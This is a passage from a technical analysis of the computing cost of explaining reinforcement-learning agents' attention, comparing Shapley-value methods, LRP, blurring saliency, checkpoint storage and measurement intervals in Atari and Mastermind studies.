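Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires evaluating all 2ⁿ sets of those features. Four objects require only 16 versions of the picture, which is little computation for a method that can detect redundant cues. If each of the 28,224 brightness values in an Atari input is treated as a feature, the number of sets has 8,497 digits.

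Averaging over visited states, as SVERL does, adds to the computation. According to Beechey and Şimşek, the number of terms in one explanation is the number of sets times the number of states, which is 256 × 53 = 13,568 even in Mastermind-222. Explaining behaviour or prediction only involves summing outputs that the network has to compute once. For outcomes, the agent's return must be estimated separately for each combination of a state and a set.

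Most of the totals in the table are small compared with the computation needed for training. A DQN agent trains on eight stored steps for every new one, so over 10 million steps of play it sends about 80 million stored steps forwards and backwards through the network. Blurring at every fifth pixel adds 2.9 million forward passes per agent, less than 4% of that total. Only blurring at every pixel, which takes 71 million passes per agent, comes close to the training total.

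### Whether LRP is cheaper than perturbation

Beylier and colleagues chose LRP partly because it takes less computation than perturbation methods, which need many forward passes for each input. This is true for a single map, which takes one pass with LRP and 289 with blurring.

LRP may not save computation when it is used to produce an attention profile. The procedure runs one short pass from the output to the last hidden layer and then one pass for each selected unit. If all passes take the same amount of computation, LRP loses its advantage once the procedure selects more than 288 units. An LRP pass can take more computation than a forward pass, because the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 adds up the positive contributions separately at each layer. If it takes twice as much, the break-even point is about 144 units. The number of units selected depends on how evenly they share the relevance. If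 300 units had equal shares, the procedure would need 270 of them to reach 90% of the relevance.

Blurring also provides more information per pass about hidden units. One forward pass on a blurred picture shows how all 512 units respond to blurring one patch, so 289 passes are enough to map every unit. A backward pass covers all the pixels but only one unit.

However, the current version of the profile doesn't need a separate map for each unit. At each layer, LRP multiplies the incoming relevance by fractions that depend on the picture and the weights but not on the relevance itself. Starting from two units at once therefore gives the sum of their two maps. Researchers can start a single pass from all the selected units, giving each unit k its relevance Rₖ, and get exactly the same profile from the formula. In the earlier Pong example, the ball would again score 0.342.

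This reduces the computation to two passes per state, one of them very short, so the study needs 800,000 passes instead of up to 205 million. LRP then takes less computation than blurring for profiles too.

The 2024 measures still need a separate map for each unit, because their pixel averages and thresholds apply to individual maps and don't work on a sum of maps.

### How many images and units

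When Beylier and colleagues varied the number of images and the relevance threshold, they recorded computing time as well as the profiles. They used Sobol analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from each setting and from their interaction. Using more images took longer but changed the overall pattern little, so they settled on 50. They kept the threshold at 90%.

A rough calculation supports 50 states as a compromise. If an object's share of attention varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its average over N states is 0.2/√N, or about 0.03 for 50 states.

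| Images | Standard error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 4 |

An error of about 3 percentage points hardly matters when DQN agents give the bricks 60% of their attention and A2C agents give them 20%, but it matters a great deal when two objects differ by only 5 points. The calculation assumes the images are a random sample, so it does not cover errors from choosing the wrong kind of states.

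If one pass handles all the units together, using a threshold to leave some out saves no time, so the only remaining reason to do it is to reduce noise. But leaving units out changes the result slightly. Suppose all relevance is positive, the retained units hold exactly 90% of it, and an object receives 60% of the relevance from those units. Its share over all units could then be anywhere from 54%, if the omitted units give it nothing, to 64%, if they give it everything.

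The sensitivity analysis took a lot of computation. If the sampler spread its 3,072 combinations evenly between 5 and 200 images, it used about 100 images per combination, or roughly 315,000 images per agent. A trajectory of 200 checkpoints uses 10,000 images. Computing the unit maps once for 200 images and then recombining them would test both settings with far less computation, although it would not measure how running time depends on the settings.

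### How often to measure

Beylier and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies of attention during training had fewer than a dozen measurements per run. Their later study measured much more often. To balance detail against computing time, they chose the interval between measurements for each game and algorithm based on how many steps the agent needed before its score rose.

These intervals have no stated unit, and the numbers look inconsistent at first. In Breakout, the interval is 300 for A2C, 200 for PPO and 50,000 for DQN and QR-DQN. If they were all measured in single game steps, an A2C agent would need about 33,000 profiles over 10 million steps and a DQN agent only 200.

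The likely explanation is that A2C and PPO agents trained on 100 copies of the game at once. If the interval counts rounds in which every copy advances one step, multiplying it by 100 gives the number of game steps. The table shows the listed numbers with the resulting game steps in brackets.

| Game | A2C | PPO | DQN and QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 (10,000) | 40 (4,000) | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 300 (30,000) | 200 (20,000) | 50,000 |
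| Space Invaders | 100 (10,000) | 100 (10,000) | 10,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 250 (25,000) | 100 (10,000) | 10,000 |

Under this reading, all the intervals lie between 4,000 and 50,000 steps, and several match exactly. Ten million steps of Breakout would give 333 profiles for an A2C agent, 500 for a PPO agent and 200 for a DQN agent. A reader who took the numbers literally could badly misjudge how much computation the study needed and how precisely its profiles show when attention changed.

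Measuring at even intervals is wasteful if attention changes mostly early in training, as it did in these games. Researchers could save 200 checkpoints, measure every tenth one, and then measure the nine checkpoints in each gap where the attention profile changed. With four such gaps, they would measure 20 + 36 = 56 checkpoints instead of 200. They would miss a shift that began and reversed within one gap, but they could still look for it later in the saved checkpoints.

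### Storing checkpoints or training again

That plan depends on saved networks. The usual Atari network has about 1.7 million weights, which take up less than 7 megabytes at four bytes each, so the 8,000 checkpoints of the example study would need about 54 gigabytes. In their 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues described saving the network during training as memory-intensive, but 54 gigabytes is less than half of the 125 gigabytes of working memory they list for training. They preferred to monitor attention as the agent learned, which is also possible with saved files, since a second program can analyse each one as it appears.

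Without saved checkpoints, every change to the analysis requires training new agents. To repeat their Atari results with three other saliency methods, Beylier and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm and game for each method, a total of 120 agents across four algorithms and two games. Training an arm agent took several days, so for the arms they repeated only the moving-button comparison, and only with gradients.

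Saved checkpoints would have let researchers repeat these analyses with much less computation. The repetitions would also have been more informative, because researchers could have applied every method to the same agents. When each method is applied to separately trained agents, some of the disagreement between methods may come from differences between training runs.

### What a fixed set of states saves

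Beylier and colleagues used a fixed probe dataset, so they needed only 50 labelled inputs per environment. The example study would need 400,000 if it collected a separate set from each checkpoint.

The saving depends on how often the agent produces usable states. If one stack of frames in ten passes the filter, collecting 50 states takes about 500 decisions. Doing this at 200 checkpoints takes 100,000 decisions per agent, or 1% of a 10-million-step run. If only one in a thousand passes, as might happen with a Space Invaders agent that seldom shoots, the same collection takes 10 million decisions, as many as the whole training run.

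Labelling took almost no work in these environments, because the researchers could get objects' positions from the game's memory, the objects' colours or the physics simulator. With camera pictures, labelling might be the most time-consuming part of the analysis. At one minute per picture, 50 pictures take less than an hour to label by hand, and 400,000 take more than 6,600 hours.

Researchers also have to collect a fixed set of states in advance. Half of the states in the main study came from trained A2C agents, so those agents had to be trained before anyone could measure the first checkpoint on the full set. This is not a problem when researchers analyse saved networks, but anyone who wants to monitor an agent while it learns a new game has to train others first.

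### Training networks that explain

By contrast, FastSVERL's explanation networks need long training but can then estimate all the credits for a state in a single forward pass. Beechey and Şimşek report the average number of updates until training settled in three large versions of Mastermind.

| Features | States (at least) | Network for the values v(C) | Network for the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
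| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million updates | 0.73 million updates |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million updates | 0.78 million updates |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million updates | 0.71 million updates |

The number of states grows about 6,500-fold from the first row to the last, but the number of updates hardly changes. This seems to conflict with another of their experiments, which used a grid world with an adjustable number of dimensions and side length. In that experiment, the number of updates needed grew with the number of states, while adding features without changing the number of states made little difference.

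The two experiments used different stopping points, which may explain the conflict. In the grid world, training continued until the loss reached 0.01. In the large Mastermind games, it continued only until the network stopped improving, which can happen while accuracy is still poor. The agent may also visit only a small part of the larger games. The flat number of updates is encouraging, but it does not show that the same amount of training gives the same accuracy. The updates also cannot be converted into hours, because Beechey and Şimşek did not record their computing resources.

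Beechey and Şimşek also tested a way to skip the first network, which learns the average v(C). The program draws one state that shares the known features and uses the agent's action probability there as the second network's target. Each target is noisy, but the noise averages out because the network learns from many of them. They prove that the best solution is still the exact Shapley values. In Mastermind-222, this roughly halved the total training time, and the credits were as accurate as those learned from exact values of v(C).

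The saving will be hard to obtain for agents that take images as input. The program can easily find matching states among the 53 states of Mastermind-222, but it will rarely find them among Atari frames, because almost every frame is unique.

Repeated measurement takes far more computation. If researchers trained both networks from scratch at each of 200 checkpoints, with about 1.9 million updates each time, they would need about 380 million updates per agent. The DQN agent in the example makes only about 2.5 million updates in all of its training.

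Updating the explanation networks alongside the agent takes less computation. In Mastermind-222, one or two explanation updates per agent update were too few, while 10 or 50 kept the error fairly low. For the example agent, 10 per agent update would mean 25 million explanation updates, and 50 would mean 125 million. These ratios come from one small game, and an agent whose policy changes faster may need more explanation updates per agent update.

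For a small probe dataset, estimating credits by sampling may be better than training explanation networks. Beechey and Şimşek decided against sampling because the estimates apply to only one state and have to be repeated whenever the policy changes. That is a good reason when explaining millions of states, but an attention profile needs only about 50. With 36 features and 128 random orders, as Kim and Park used, each state requires 4,608 values of v(C). If each value averages ten matching states, 50 states require about 2.3 million lookups of stored outputs. A lookup takes far less compute than a training update, but the difficulty is again finding the matching states.

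### Readable gradients from a copied agent

A gradient map takes only one backward pass to compute, but it often looks speckled. *Achieving Efficient Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning via Policy Distillation and Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. Beylier and colleagues cite the paper on how much computation perturbation methods require. Policy distillation trains a new network to reproduce an existing agent's choices. Input gradient regularization adds a penalty for steep slopes at the input, applied selectively here. The aim is a network that acts like the original agent but has gradient maps that people can read without needing 20 noisy or 289 blurred copies of the input.

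Training a copy makes sense if the copy then replaces the original, because the maps describe the network that makes the decisions. It is a poor way to study how the original learned, because a copy must be trained for every checkpoint and may rely on different features. If the ball and the opponent's paddle nearly always indicate the same move, a copy that follows the ball can match every choice of an agent that follows the paddle. The penalty makes this more likely because it changes which inputs the copy responds to.

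### Where to economise first

Saving checkpoints and running one combined LRP pass are the best first steps because neither changes the profile. Reusing a fixed set of states comes next, but only if the question is about the network and not about what the agent relies on in its current games.

A coarser blurring grid takes fewer passes, but it can damage the maps slightly or badly, depending on the spacing. The mask that Beylier and colleagues used has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. With a blur at every fifth pixel, a ball midway between four grid points is 3.5 pixels from each, and at that distance the mask still has exp(−0.25) = 78% of its full strength. Blurring at every tenth pixel reduces the number of passes from 289 to 81, but a ball midway between four grid points then gets only 37% of the full strength. Because the score depends on the square of the change in the output, the ball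 could almost vanish from some maps but not others, depending on its position.

Using fewer agents saves the most, because there is less training to do, but it also does the most harm. If an object's share varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.032 with ten agents and 0.058 with three. More images or checkpoints can't make up for this, since they only add detail about the same three agents.

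Behavioural tests are a poor place to save computation because they use relatively little of it. The recolouring test in Breakout takes ten games in each of three conditions. If a game lasts 1,500 decisions, testing 40 agents at ten points in training takes 18 million forward passes, less than a sixth of what blurring at every fifth pixel would require in the example study.
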